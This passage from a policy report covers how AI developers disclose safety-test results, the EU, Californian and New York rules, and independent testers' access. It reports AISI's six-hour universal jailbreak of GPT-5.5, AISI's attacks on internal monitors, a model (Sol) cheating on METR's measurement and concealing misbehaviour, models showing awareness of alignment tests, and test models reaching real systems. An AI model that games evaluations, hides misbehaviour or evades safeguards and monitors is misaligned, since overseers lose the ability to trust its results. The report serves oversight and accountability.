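But a report that gives only passes and failures doesn't show how close each result was. On the four biology tests for the High threshold, such a report on GPT-5.6 would list three passes and one failure. Readers would not learn that Sol was 24.5 points above the threshold in virology, or that it missed the threshold on published procedures by 10.5 points. They also could not see successive models approaching a threshold until one crossed it.

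Whether a model crosses a threshold can also depend on an unreported choice. For instance, whether GPT-5.4 Thinking passed the tacit-knowledge threshold depended on how OpenAI counted refusals. A company that reports a result only as "crossed" or "not crossed" should therefore also publish the threshold, the version tested and how it counted refusals. None of these details would help an attacker.

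#### Confidential disclosure

Bowen and colleagues propose that a company give its full methods and results to a government body such as an AI safety institute. That body would then write a public summary, which the company would include in its system card. This improves on an ordinary system card because the company no longer decides alone what the public learns.

OpenAI did part of this with its new biological scenarios. It shared them with selected outsiders, whose involvement helped shape six new proxy tasks for testing the safeguards. In early tests, the safeguards caught 93.5% of the key prompts that red-teamers used when attempting these tasks. But the card doesn't name the outsiders or give their opinion of the scenarios, so readers have no independent reason to think the tasks resemble the real danger.

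#### A statement from someone who saw the details

STREAM would fill that gap with a statement from an independent third party. McCaslin and colleagues still count a withheld sensitive detail as reported if the company confirms that it shared the detail with the third party and the report includes that party's statement.

Such a statement is more useful when it is specific. A reader learns almost nothing from "An independent expert reviewed our test", but would learn much more from "A retired locksmith studied all 40 questions, found 31 of them relevant to burglary and disagreed with the answer key on two." The reader would still have to trust the locksmith, and would want to know who paid for the review.

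A company can also publish one question with the dangerous parts blacked out and have the reviewer confirm that the question is typical. Companies also keep questions private so that future models don't learn the answers in training, but Reed and colleagues point out that publishing a single example preserves most of that protection.

### How companies' reports compare

When Bowen and colleagues surveyed the leading developers in early 2025, few had reported tests both with and without safeguards.

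| Developer and model | Tests without safeguards | Tests with safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o1 | Scores and methods | Scores and methods |
| Anthropic, Claude 3 and 3.5 | Whether a "low-refusal" version crossed thresholds | None |
| Google, Gemini 1.5 | None | Capability tests, and a remark that refusals had increased |
| Meta, Llama 3.1 (chemical, biological and similar threats) | One sentence reporting no meaningful uplift, with the version unclear | The same sentence |
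| Alibaba, Qwen-2 | None | Brief results for crime, fraud, pornography and privacy |
| DeepSeek, V3 | None | None |

The survey found that outside testers, including METR and the UK institute, had also worked mainly with safeguarded models. In 2026, however, SecureBio tested versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra that had no trained refusals.

#### Grades for model reports

Reed and colleagues looked more closely at three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two of the researchers independently graded the report against STREAM. All three researchers then settled any disagreements and sent the results to the companies for comment.

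No report met most of the criteria well. For their best-reported tests, OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, Anthropic 11 of 23 and Google 5 of 19. Sixteen of the 23 criteria were partly met by at least one company, and eight were fully met by at least one. Companies could therefore improve their reports a good deal by copying one another. For example, Google gave confidence intervals for its virology scores but no human baseline, while OpenAI and Anthropic did the reverse.

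None of the reports met the other seven criteria. The missing items included sample questions, full details of elicitation, and specific results that would have changed the conclusion. OpenAI's account of the troubleshooting test for GPT-5.6, written more than a year later, still lacks a sample question and a full description of elicitation.

The grades should be read with some caution because all three graders had helped to write STREAM, and the companies had published their reports before the standard existed. Even so, the typical report was probably worse than these grades suggest, because Reed and colleagues chose some of the most detailed reports of their time, and some companies had published no report at all for their leading models.

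#### Grades for safety frameworks

Besides reports on what they did for individual models, companies publish safety frameworks, which describe what they have promised to do for all their models. Stelling and colleagues graded the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion from 0% to 100%, giving phrases such as "we may consider" lower scores than firm commitments. The overall score weights four areas equally: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them (with safeguards, for example) and governance. The table shows where each company did best and worst.

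| Company | Overall score | Best area | Worst area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | Governance (49%) | Analysing risks (21%) |
| OpenAI | 33% | Treating risks (38%) | Analysing risks (28%) |
| G42 | 24% | Governance (38%) | Identifying risks (17%) |
| Meta | 21% | Analysing risks (27%) | Governance (15%) |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | Treating risks (27%) | Governance (12%) |
| Microsoft | 18% | Treating risks (28%) | Identifying risks (7%) |
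| Amazon | 18% | Treating risks (23%) | Identifying risks (11%) |
| xAI | 16% | Identifying risks (22%) | Treating risks (5%) |
| NVIDIA | 16% | Governance (23%) | Analysing risks (11%) |
| Magic | 11% | Analysing risks (14%) | Treating risks (8%) |
| Naver | 10% | Governance (18%) | Identifying and analysing risks (7% each) |
| Cohere | 8% | Treating risks (12%) | Analysing risks (5%) |

The median score among the 12 companies is 18%. A company that matched the best commitment any of them had made on each criterion would score 54%. The scores are low partly because the standard is demanding (Stelling and colleagues call it aspirational), but companies could close much of the gap by adopting commitments that others have already made.

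Readers should not take small differences in rank seriously. Meta scored one point more than Google DeepMind, while another project, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. AI Lab Watch also considered evidence such as model reports and safety research, whereas Stelling and colleagues graded only the frameworks. Their organisation, SaferAI, had also helped G42 write the framework that came third. The scores also go out of date quickly. Anthropic's is for the May 2025 version of its policy, which it replaced in February 2026.

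What a company does can also differ from its framework. xAI had committed to sharing its test results but released Grok 4 without a model report. Other companies may take precautions they have never written down. Like STREAM, this grading covers what a document contains but not whether the contents are wise, so a company could score well for clearly defining capability thresholds that are far too high.

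## What must developers disclose, and to whom?

When xAI released Grok 4 without a model report in July 2025, no law in force required one. The European Union and California have since made some disclosure compulsory, and New York is about to do the same. Their rules differ in which models they cover, who sees the results, and whether a developer must test with safeguards, without them, or both.

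### The European Union

The EU's AI Act puts its main testing duties on developers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". These models have capabilities close to the most advanced and could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Under Article 55, the developer must evaluate the model, including through documented adversarial testing. It must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft and attack. The article doesn't specify whether to test the model with or without safeguards.

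Most of the detail is in the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), drafted by working groups under Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio, Marietje Schaake and other experts. Developers may sign the Code or show compliance with the Act another way. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral and Anthropic committed to signing in July 2025 and Meta refused, according to the web page *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*. Meta's refusal does not exempt it from Article 55.

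#### The comparison with and without safeguards

Bowen and colleagues welcomed a measure in the second draft of the Code under which developers would compare a model's risk "both with and without safety and security mitigations". They warned that later drafts might drop it.

The final Code keeps the comparison but changes the wording. The developer must compare the risks with safeguards in place to the risks "with the model fully elicited". In the burglary example, the developer would report 12 additional burglaries a year with safeguards and 300 without them.

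The new wording is stricter in one way because it requires full elicitation, which means at least matching what the relevant attackers could get out of the model, with fine-tuning and better tools if necessary. Under the draft, a developer might have switched off the filters, run a careless test and reported the result. But "fully elicited" is not quite the same as "without safeguards". Testers get a helpful-only version only "if it exists", so the Code doesn't explicitly oblige developers to build one. In practice, a developer whose model refuses dangerous work would find it hard to comply without somehow removing the refusals. The Code also instructs developers to give testers enough engineering support to find refusals that artificially lower a score.

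Developers compare levels of risk here rather than test scores, and may describe those levels in words such as "moderate" and "critical". This avoids the problem OpenAI saw with re-running capability tests on a model that refuses to answer.

#### The report to the AI Office

The comparison is part of a Model Report that the developer sends to the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisor for these models. Under the Code, the developer must also use the report to justify releasing the model and to state which foreseeable changes would undermine that justification. The report includes all relevant test results, the scoring and elicitation methods, and at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

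The developer must also test its safeguards under attack. How thorough this testing must be depends on how much the case for release relies on those safeguards, so a developer with a convincing inability argument can do less.

The developer must give the AI Office the report by the time the model goes on the market, redacting only what national security law requires. If the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the full report can arrive up to 15 business days late, provided the developer sends an interim version without delay. The interim version must include the reasons for release but not necessarily the test results, so the public could be using a model for three weeks before the regulator sees how it scored.

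A developer that deliberately changes a model must finish a new assessment and update the report before releasing the changed version. For its most capable models, it must also send an update at least every six months, unless the model has not changed, a stronger one is due in less than a month, or the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed.

Developers have to tell the public much less. They need to publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and may remove information that is commercially sensitive or would weaken the safeguards. The Code does not require them to publish the comparison of risks.

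A developer must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved. On 20 July, OpenAI connected its tests to the Hugging Face break-in, so a report under this rule would have been due by 25 July.

#### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained enforcement powers over general-purpose AI models on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model before release, restrict access to it and fine the developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). A package of amendments has delayed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems until December 2027 or later (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026), but the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models took effect on schedule. For models already on the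 market when the duties began in August 2025, enforcement starts in 2027 (SCL, *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, 2025).

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within about a month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Some news reports mention requests to more than 30 companies, which according to Mondaq concerned copyright and training data. A separate set, sent to developers of some of the most advanced models, covered safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. A developer that ignores a request or gives a misleading answer risks the same maximum fine.

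The Commission is also building secure environments where it can test models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). In November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their safety incidents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the questions covered the number of incidents, their effects in the EU, the changes the companies made in response, and evidence that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

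These are early steps. Uuk also describes an open letter in which civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament ask the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations and, where necessary, fines or removal from the market. The signatories point out that the most demanding duties still depend on what developers declare about themselves.

### California and New York

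California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million count as large developers and have heavier duties. Digital Policy Alert's *Act on frontier models and artificial intelligence including capacity building* records the same revenue threshold.

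A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. When it releases a new or substantially modified model, it must also publish a transparency report. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* lists the report's contents, including the model's capabilities, the results of risk assessments, the role of outside evaluators and the measures taken to reduce risk. The developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally.

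California therefore entitles the public to more information than the EU does, but entitles the regulator to less. California's law doesn't prescribe particular tests or require a comparison with and without safeguards. According to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*, the final law also omitted the third-party audits in earlier proposals. Bowen and colleagues note that even SB 1047, a stricter bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, did not explicitly require results both with and without safeguards.

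California requires a large developer to follow its own published framework. If the framework promises tests of both capabilities and safeguards, the state's Attorney General can seek a penalty when the developer skips either. This makes voluntary promises enforceable, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less, or to write "may" instead of "will".

California's penalty is at most $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that only just counts as large. The EU's maximum for a company with a turnover of €20 billion would be €600 million. In California, the risk of a public finding against them probably deters the largest developers more than the penalty does.

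New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, with agreed amendments that brought it close to California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have to publish a safety framework and report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. Penalties will be up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act does not explicitly require developers to compare models with and without safeguards.

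### How OpenAI combines its EU and Californian duties

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, shows how one company tries to satisfy the EU and California with a single process.

| | In the EU | In California |
|---|---|---|
| The framework serves as | The public summary of OpenAI's safety and security framework | The frontier AI framework |
| OpenAI records its results in | A Safety and Security Model Report | A transparency report |
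| Responsible company | OpenAI Ireland Limited | OpenAI OpCo LLC |

The legal framework covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, which are much smaller disasters than those OpenAI's own Preparedness Framework addresses. The capability levels are much the same, though. In biology, Tier 2 of the legal framework repeats the Preparedness Framework's definition of High, and Tier 3 repeats its definition of Critical. OpenAI can therefore use one set of capability tests for its own policy and for both jurisdictions.

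OpenAI commits to assessing a model's capabilities and the effectiveness of its safeguards, but its public framework doesn't mention the comparison of risks that the EU Code requires. OpenAI may make that comparison in its confidential Model Report.

Two other parts of the framework fit the Code less well. Signatories must define measurable risk tiers for each of four named risks, including harmful manipulation. OpenAI lists no tiers for harmful manipulation and argues that monitoring after release may deal with it better than tests before release. Signatories must also have at least one tier that the model has not reached. OpenAI's highest cyber tier has the same definition as Critical, which Astra reached in September, so the May framework has no cyber tier above the one Astra reached. OpenAI may have dealt with both points in the unpublished version or in a later update, but readers of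 the public version can't tell.

### Two binding regimes in Asia

China prescribes tests of safeguards in more detail than the EU or California. Companies must pass a security assessment and register before they launch a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. A 2024 technical standard, TC260-003, specifies that the service should refuse at least 95% of a sample of prohibited questions and no more than 5% of a sample of acceptable ones. The questions mostly concern political, illegal or discriminatory content, and the standard does not require a test of what the model could do without its safeguards.

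South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power to assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life and to report to the government. The Act does not specify whether they should test a model without safeguards.

### The US federal government

No federal law requires developers to disclose these test results. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, relies on developers' cooperation. Under the order, national security agencies set up a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities and use it to identify "covered frontier models". They ask participating developers to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before its first release to "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure.

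Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that the White House completed the testing framework by its August deadline. The government invites companies to take part but can't compel them. The framework is meant to measure only a model's hacking abilities, not how well its safeguards hold. The threshold is not public, so an announcement that a model fell below it would be hard to interpret.

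The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluation standards. It also criticises the lack of public criteria for choosing trusted partners and proposes that the National Institute of Standards and Technology publish such criteria.

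A second technical opinion would help, and these centres don't depend on money from AI developers. But the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, sponsors several of them, so they would be more independent of the companies than of the government. The proposal would also leave participation voluntary.

A bill in Congress goes further. On 24 September, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, which would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*). Penalties could reach $250,000 per violation per day. At that rate, the penalty for one violation would exceed California's maximum on the fifth day. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, which may help the proposal, but the senators will have to reintroduce the bill if it doesn't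 pass before the new Congress begins in January.

### Should disclosure be mandatory?

Voluntary reporting has left large gaps, even in some of the most detailed company reports. Bowen and colleagues accept that an industry norm could help, but they want a legal requirement that explicitly covers both kinds of test, because lawmakers may otherwise leave one out.

Competition strengthens the case for mandatory reporting. A company that reveals that testers broke its safeguards in six hours may lose customers to a rival that never ran the test. If both must report, a company is less likely to lose business by being candid. A regulator that receives everyone's results can also notice when one company's tests are much easier than another's.

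*Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a submission in the German parliament's lobbying register, argues that some of that draft's provisions are overly complex and inflexible, and would use up limited risk-management resources for no clear benefit. This is a fair concern, since the people who write reports are often the people who would otherwise run tests. But the largest developers already do much of this work. Brundage, in *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, judged even that draft's most intensive requirements mostly feasible for big companies. The final Code also allows smaller companies to give less detail.

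A more serious objection is that a law can lock in a poor method. If lawmakers had copied OpenAI's 2023 scorecard, they would have required a method that the company has since called flawed. Rules that set a question for developers to answer, such as how much risk remains when people attack the safeguards, are less likely to go out of date than rules that name a test. But a rule that sets a question is also easier to satisfy with a weak answer, so the regulator needs staff who can recognise one.

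Mandatory disclosure can also discourage testing, because a company that has to report every dangerous ability it finds may search less thoroughly. The EU Code counters this by setting a minimum standard of elicitation, but the AI Office can enforce that standard only if it can tell a serious attempt from a half-hearted one.

On balance, the case for confidential disclosure to a competent authority is strong for the most capable models, because their potential harm is large and confidentiality avoids most of the information hazard. The case for publishing everything is weaker, though a law could reasonably require developers to tell the public which thresholds a model crossed and how they tested it.

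### Which rules require both kinds of result

The table compares the European and American rules as of early December 2026.

| Rule | Models covered | Results required | Recipient and timing | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for developers that follow the Code | The most advanced general-purpose models | Risk with safeguards compared with risk when fully elicited, plus all relevant test results | AI Office, by release or up to 15 business days later; limited public summary | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
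| EU AI Act, for other developers | The same | Evaluations and adversarial tests, with the condition of the model unspecified | AI Office, on request | The same |
| California | Trained with over 10^26 operations; most duties apply above $500 million in revenue | Summary of risk assessments made under the company's own framework | Public, by release; state office for risks from internal use | $1 million per violation |
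| New York, from January 2027 | Similar to California | Similar to California | Public and state | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Executive Order 14409 | Models above a classified cyber threshold | Cyber capability | Federal government, up to 30 days before trusted partners get access | None |

Only the EU Code explicitly requires developers to compare a model's test results with and without safeguards, and only the AI Office is sure to see the comparison. A developer that doesn't follow the Code could argue that Article 55 permits it to test only the safeguarded model, though it would struggle to show that it had assessed the risk of the model being jailbroken or stolen. In California, a company must run both kinds of test only if its own framework promises both, as OpenAI's does.

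## How far can outsiders check the results?

Under disclosure laws, developers report their results to a regulator or the public, but they still choose, run and describe most of the tests themselves. To check the results, outsiders have to repeat some of the tests or examine how the developer ran them. How much they can verify depends on what the developer lets them see and for how long.

### What each kind of access can confirm

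The table lists the main kinds of access, roughly from the shallowest to the deepest.

| Access | Claim a tester can check | What the tester still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Public product | Ordinary customers can't easily get prohibited help | What the model could do without safeguards |
| Early interface to the product | The same claim, before release | Whether the developer changes the product afterwards |
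| Helpful-only version | The model lacks a dangerous ability | Whether the model is deliberately underperforming |
| Safeguards' internal labels and rules | The monitors flag what the developer says they flag | How long an attacker without this view would need |
| The model's written reasoning | A score reflects an honest attempt at the task | What the model leaves out of its reasoning |
| Weights, or tools for inspecting and retraining the model | Fine-tuning brings out no hidden ability | How the company uses the model and responds to warnings |
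| Internal documents and records | The company ran the tests it describes and acted on the results | Anything missing from the records |

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that limits on the number of requests may also prevent a tester with only a public account from collecting enough results to be statistically meaningful. Such a tester can find a danger only after customers already have the model.

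Charnock and colleagues group access to the model into three levels. With black-box access, the tester sends requests and reads the answers, sometimes along with the model's reasoning. With grey-box access, the tester also gets a partial view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. White-box access gives the tester a full view of the internals and the ability to fine-tune the model. Charnock and colleagues treat information and time separately from access, which seems right, since someone who has the weights for two days may learn less than someone with a good interface and a month to use it.

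Developers and testers don't use labels such as "grey box" consistently. OpenAI describes AISI's access to GPT-5.6 as "extensive grey box access", meaning a view inside the safeguards, while Charnock and colleagues use the term for a view inside the model. A report that gives only the label could mislead readers about what the tester saw.

### Who saw what

The four best-known outside testers of GPT-5.6 Sol had different kinds of access.

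| Tester | Subject | Access |
|---|---|---|
| SecureBio | Biological ability | Two pre-release copies and a railfree version, with biological filters off |
| METR | Ability in software and AI research | The final version and a railfree one, full written reasoning, and answers to a questionnaire about risk |
| Apollo Research | Deception and sabotage | Not stated in OpenAI's summary |
| AISI | Cyber ability, sabotage, monitoring and safeguards | Early access, full written reasoning, and the safeguards' rules, reasoning and live labels |

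SecureBio tested Sol with the filters off, so it could check what the model knew about biology but not whether the product would keep that knowledge from a customer. AISI could check the cyber safeguards in detail. OpenAI does not report giving the model's weights to any of the four outside groups.

METR learned the most about the company itself, because OpenAI also told it about incidents in which the model had misbehaved internally. But METR still had to trust what OpenAI told it. After Sol's cheating made METR's own measurement unreliable, METR had to rely partly on benchmark scores from OpenAI. An outside evaluator's conclusion can therefore depend on company data that the evaluator never checked.

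For GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, OpenAI gave AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), one copy close to the launch version and another that refused fewer cyber tasks. According to OpenAI, CAISI's experts worked mainly with the first copy and switched to the second when they met a refusal. This is a sensible way to use a low-refusal copy, because it shows both which requests the product refuses and what the model can do when it doesn't refuse them.

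Anthropic and Google have also opened their models to AISI. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that a British minister told the House of Lords in June that AISI was one of a handful of organisations to have Mythos and Fable before release. AISI tested Mythos 5 in July with the cyber classifiers off, so it could examine the model's ability as well as the finished product. In its review of Anthropic's CB-2 decision, MCNAIR instead checked the company's reasoning about the evidence. AISI signed a research agreement with Google DeepMind in December 2025, and by October 2026 it was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

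As well as testing models, AISI has attacked the monitors that leading companies use internally, and it published early lessons from this work in July 2026. These attacks let AISI check the claim that a company would notice if its own model misbehaved on the company's computers. No customer could test that claim.

### The GPT-5.5 case

AISI tested GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards before the April release. After six hours of expert work, AISI had developed a universal jailbreak that obtained prohibited answers to every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied. The jailbreak also worked in long tasks where the model acted as an agent.

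OpenAI says it then updated the safeguards several times and sent AISI a version to check, but a configuration problem in that version prevented AISI from verifying whether the final safeguards worked. OpenAI had also hired or invited other outside red teams. It reports that the launch configuration blocked every serious cyber jailbreak that those teams had found and OpenAI had verified.

Shakeel Hashim's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (Transformer, 2026) gives the critics' case. He argues that without AISI's check, the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release. He accepts that the new safeguards might be robust and that account bans add protection, but objects that nobody independent could confirm that the safeguards were robust, and that OpenAI had no obligation to listen to AISI anyway. He adds that Anthropic could have done the same, and that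 no developer should make this decision alone.

In *GPT 5.5*, the blogger thezvi called the tests "pretty thin" and doubted that they would reveal a new dangerous ability. He was reassured about the release mainly by his overall impression of the model and by how people were reacting to it.

OpenAI and Hashim agree on the facts but disagree about how much OpenAI's own evidence is worth. That evidence is incomplete because OpenAI doesn't say in its account of the testing whether anyone retried AISI's jailbreak on the launch version. The jailbreaks OpenAI reports blocking came from the other red teams.

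A fresh search by AISI need not have taken long. Suppose that six hours was typical for AISI's experts against the old safeguards, and that they had the same chance of success in each hour of work. If the updates had made no difference, the probability of finding nothing in *t* hours would be

e^(−*t*/6)

After 18 hours without a new jailbreak, this probability falls to 5%, so AISI could have been fairly confident that the updates had helped. Eighteen hours is two or three days of work for one expert, though the real figure could be much higher because six hours is a single observation. Showing that the safeguards were strong would take much longer. If a new jailbreak took 40 hours on average, testers who stopped after eight hours would miss it 82% of the time.

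Later testing supports the critics. OpenAI called its safeguards for GPT-5.6 its most robust yet, but AISI still found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing. GPT-5.5's safeguards, whose final version was unverified, seem unlikely to have withstood the same team. This doesn't show that releasing GPT-5.5 caused serious harm, since an attacker would also have had to avoid a ban and make good use of the model's help. But there was a strong case for delaying the release by a few days so that OpenAI could send AISI a working version.

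### Which government tests first

AISI's access depends on voluntary agreements with foreign companies, and the US government can interrupt that access. In June 2026, the US temporarily restricted exports of Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which kept foreign users from using them. A committee of British MPs concluded from the restrictions that even allies' decisions could cut the UK off from critical technologies, according to MLex's *AI sector in UK needs sovereign strategy to avoid tech cutoff* (2026).

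Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September for approved partners only, and AISI was not among them, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, confirmed this in a letter to a parliamentary committee. He added that AISI still had early access to some of the most capable models and had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release.

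On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to AISI until the US government had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior US official said the government wanted time to secure American systems first, and that this was its policy for every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The British government played down the request's likely effect.

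The American reasoning is sensible. A model that can find unknown flaws in browsers endangers anyone who has not yet fixed them, and each additional organisation with access is another place from which the model could leak. AISI would lose little by going second if the US review ended several weeks before release, but if the review took all the time before release, AISI could test only a product that people were already using. For a time, AISI could not test Mythos 5.1 at all. Anthropic had told AISI that no organisation outside the United States had the model, so no foreign government could check Anthropic's claims about it.

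On 12 October, the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon, and working with the US government and the developers. He did not list all the models. Infosecurity Magazine reported the announcement as a resumption of testing, although The Indian Express noted that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access. Narayan was confident that AISI would be able to test new models, but warned that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

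AISI has since tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, so it has evidently regained access to Anthropic's strongest models, but its legal right to that access is no stronger than it was in September.

### Time, payment and permission to publish

Outside testers often have to work quickly. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo and AISI each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. One developer reported in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) that the longest continuous access it gave outside testers before release was between two and three weeks. The private red teams for GPT-5.6 had about five weeks.

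With more time, testers can fix faulty tests, repeat surprising results, design new tests for the specific model and let it work for longer. AISI allowed GPT-5.5 up to 50 million tokens for each attempt at a short cyber task and 100 million in its simulated networks, and performance was still improving at those limits. Testers with less time would probably have used a smaller budget and reported weaker capabilities.

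METR accepts no payment for its assessments, though OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and free use of their models. Refusing payment removes one reason to please a developer, but METR still needs the developer's goodwill to see the next model. An auditor with a paid contract that guaranteed access and publication might be freer to criticise than an unpaid tester whom the company could drop. METR can be most independent with open-weight models such as DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, which it assessed without their developer's involvement.

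#### Confidentiality

METR is unusually open about the terms on which it tested Sol. It signed a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its public post. METR understood informally that these staff would check only for confidential information, and it reports that the review did not change its conclusions or tone. METR could also freely publish anything based only on information that was already public.

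OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on private information. METR therefore warns readers not to treat its evaluation as "robust formal oversight". The published conclusions are still good evidence, since METR put its reputation behind them. But under this arrangement, readers couldn't tell whether a tester had found nothing alarming or wasn't allowed to report what it had found. A contract could remove much of this doubt by letting the developer delete only specified technical details and letting the tester say publicly if a deletion had affected its conclusions.

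#### Developers' summaries

The public learns of many outside findings only through the developer's summary. METR published its own account of Sol, so readers can compare it with OpenAI's summary. The summary fairly states that cheating had made the measurement unreliable, and it links to METR's full account. It leaves out the three estimates of Sol's time horizon, the model's concealment of misbehaviour and the note on independence. It also adds OpenAI's own, milder explanation of the cheating, that training had made the model more persistent and better at following instructions.

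A figure can be hard to interpret without the tester's own report. In April, OpenAI's summary of Apollo's work reported that GPT-5.5 showed awareness of an alignment test in 22.1% of samples. In July, its summary gave 43% for "a GPT-5.5 checkpoint" and 16% for Sol. Sol's rate is 27 points lower than the July figure for GPT-5.5 but only about six points lower than the April one. Apollo may have changed its tests, its definition of awareness or the copy of GPT-5.5 it used, and OpenAI's summaries don't explain which.

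AISI's blog has a post on GPT-5.5's cyber capabilities but none on GPT-5.6's, so readers have to rely heavily on OpenAI for AISI's findings about the later model. If testers had the right to publish their findings, readers would depend less on the developer's candour.

### Proposals for independent audits

Unlike a test, an audit examines the company as well as the model. An auditor might ask whether the developer ran the tests it describes, whether it released the version it tested, and what staff did when they received an alert. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in came close to such an audit. An ordinary test before release can't show whether training is making models behave better or only teaching them to avoid detection. METR argues that outsiders need deep access to internal systems to find out.

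Charnock and colleagues propose matching access to risk. A minor update might need only black-box access and basic documents. A large jump in ability would require grey-box access and more information, and white-box access would be suitable when the decision to release depends on the outside test. They relate these levels to the EU's Code of Practice, which has different standards of "appropriate" access but doesn't define "appropriate".

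A bill in Illinois would go further than the laws in California and New York by having someone verify that companies comply with their own safety policies. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which works on auditing, endorsed it in April, according to Transformer. thezvi would prefer that the companies agree to each run every test that any of them runs. This would make models easier to compare, but each company would still test its own models.

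#### Security

Developers' main objection is that outsiders could leak or misuse what they see. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report produced with Google's support, lists seven kinds of risk, including theft of the model, tampering, stolen passwords and access that people forget to cancel. Charnock and colleagues add that a tester could work out details of a model's design from its word probabilities, or use a helpful-only version to carry out a cyberattack. Evaluators who work for several companies might also carry know-how from one to another.

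Much of this has ordinary remedies. A developer can let testers run deep analyses through a controlled interface, so that the weights never leave its servers. It can also give testers accounts that expire automatically, and it can restrict sensitive documents to a reading room. More ambitious tools would let testers analyse a model without seeing its confidential details, but Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that these tools are still too inefficient and awkward for reliable use at scale.

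Testers need good security. In 2026, models being tested by AISI and Irregular reached real systems during cyber tests, and in October AISI described the changes it had made and the work that remained. Developers therefore have good reason to inspect a tester's sandbox before handing over an unrestricted model. The incidents are a much weaker reason to stop testers from seeing the safeguards' labels or retesting the finished product, since neither requires the weights.

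#### Cost and scarce expertise

Outside tests take up developers' staff time and can delay a release. Charnock and colleagues suggest that standard procedures and a single contact person would reduce the burden. They also argue that the benefits may outweigh the drawbacks, since companies already volunteer for outside assessments. That argument is weak, because companies volunteer the access they are comfortable giving, which is little evidence of whether they would gain from giving more.

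The shortage of experts is harder to solve. Few people can break a well-defended model or judge whether a virology answer would help an attacker, and developers compete to employ them. Business Standard describes AISI as the best-funded government AI body in the world. It assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to Hurel and colleagues. If the law required a deep audit of every release, companies might have to hire auditors who lacked the skill to find problems, and a clean report from such an auditor could be worse than no report.

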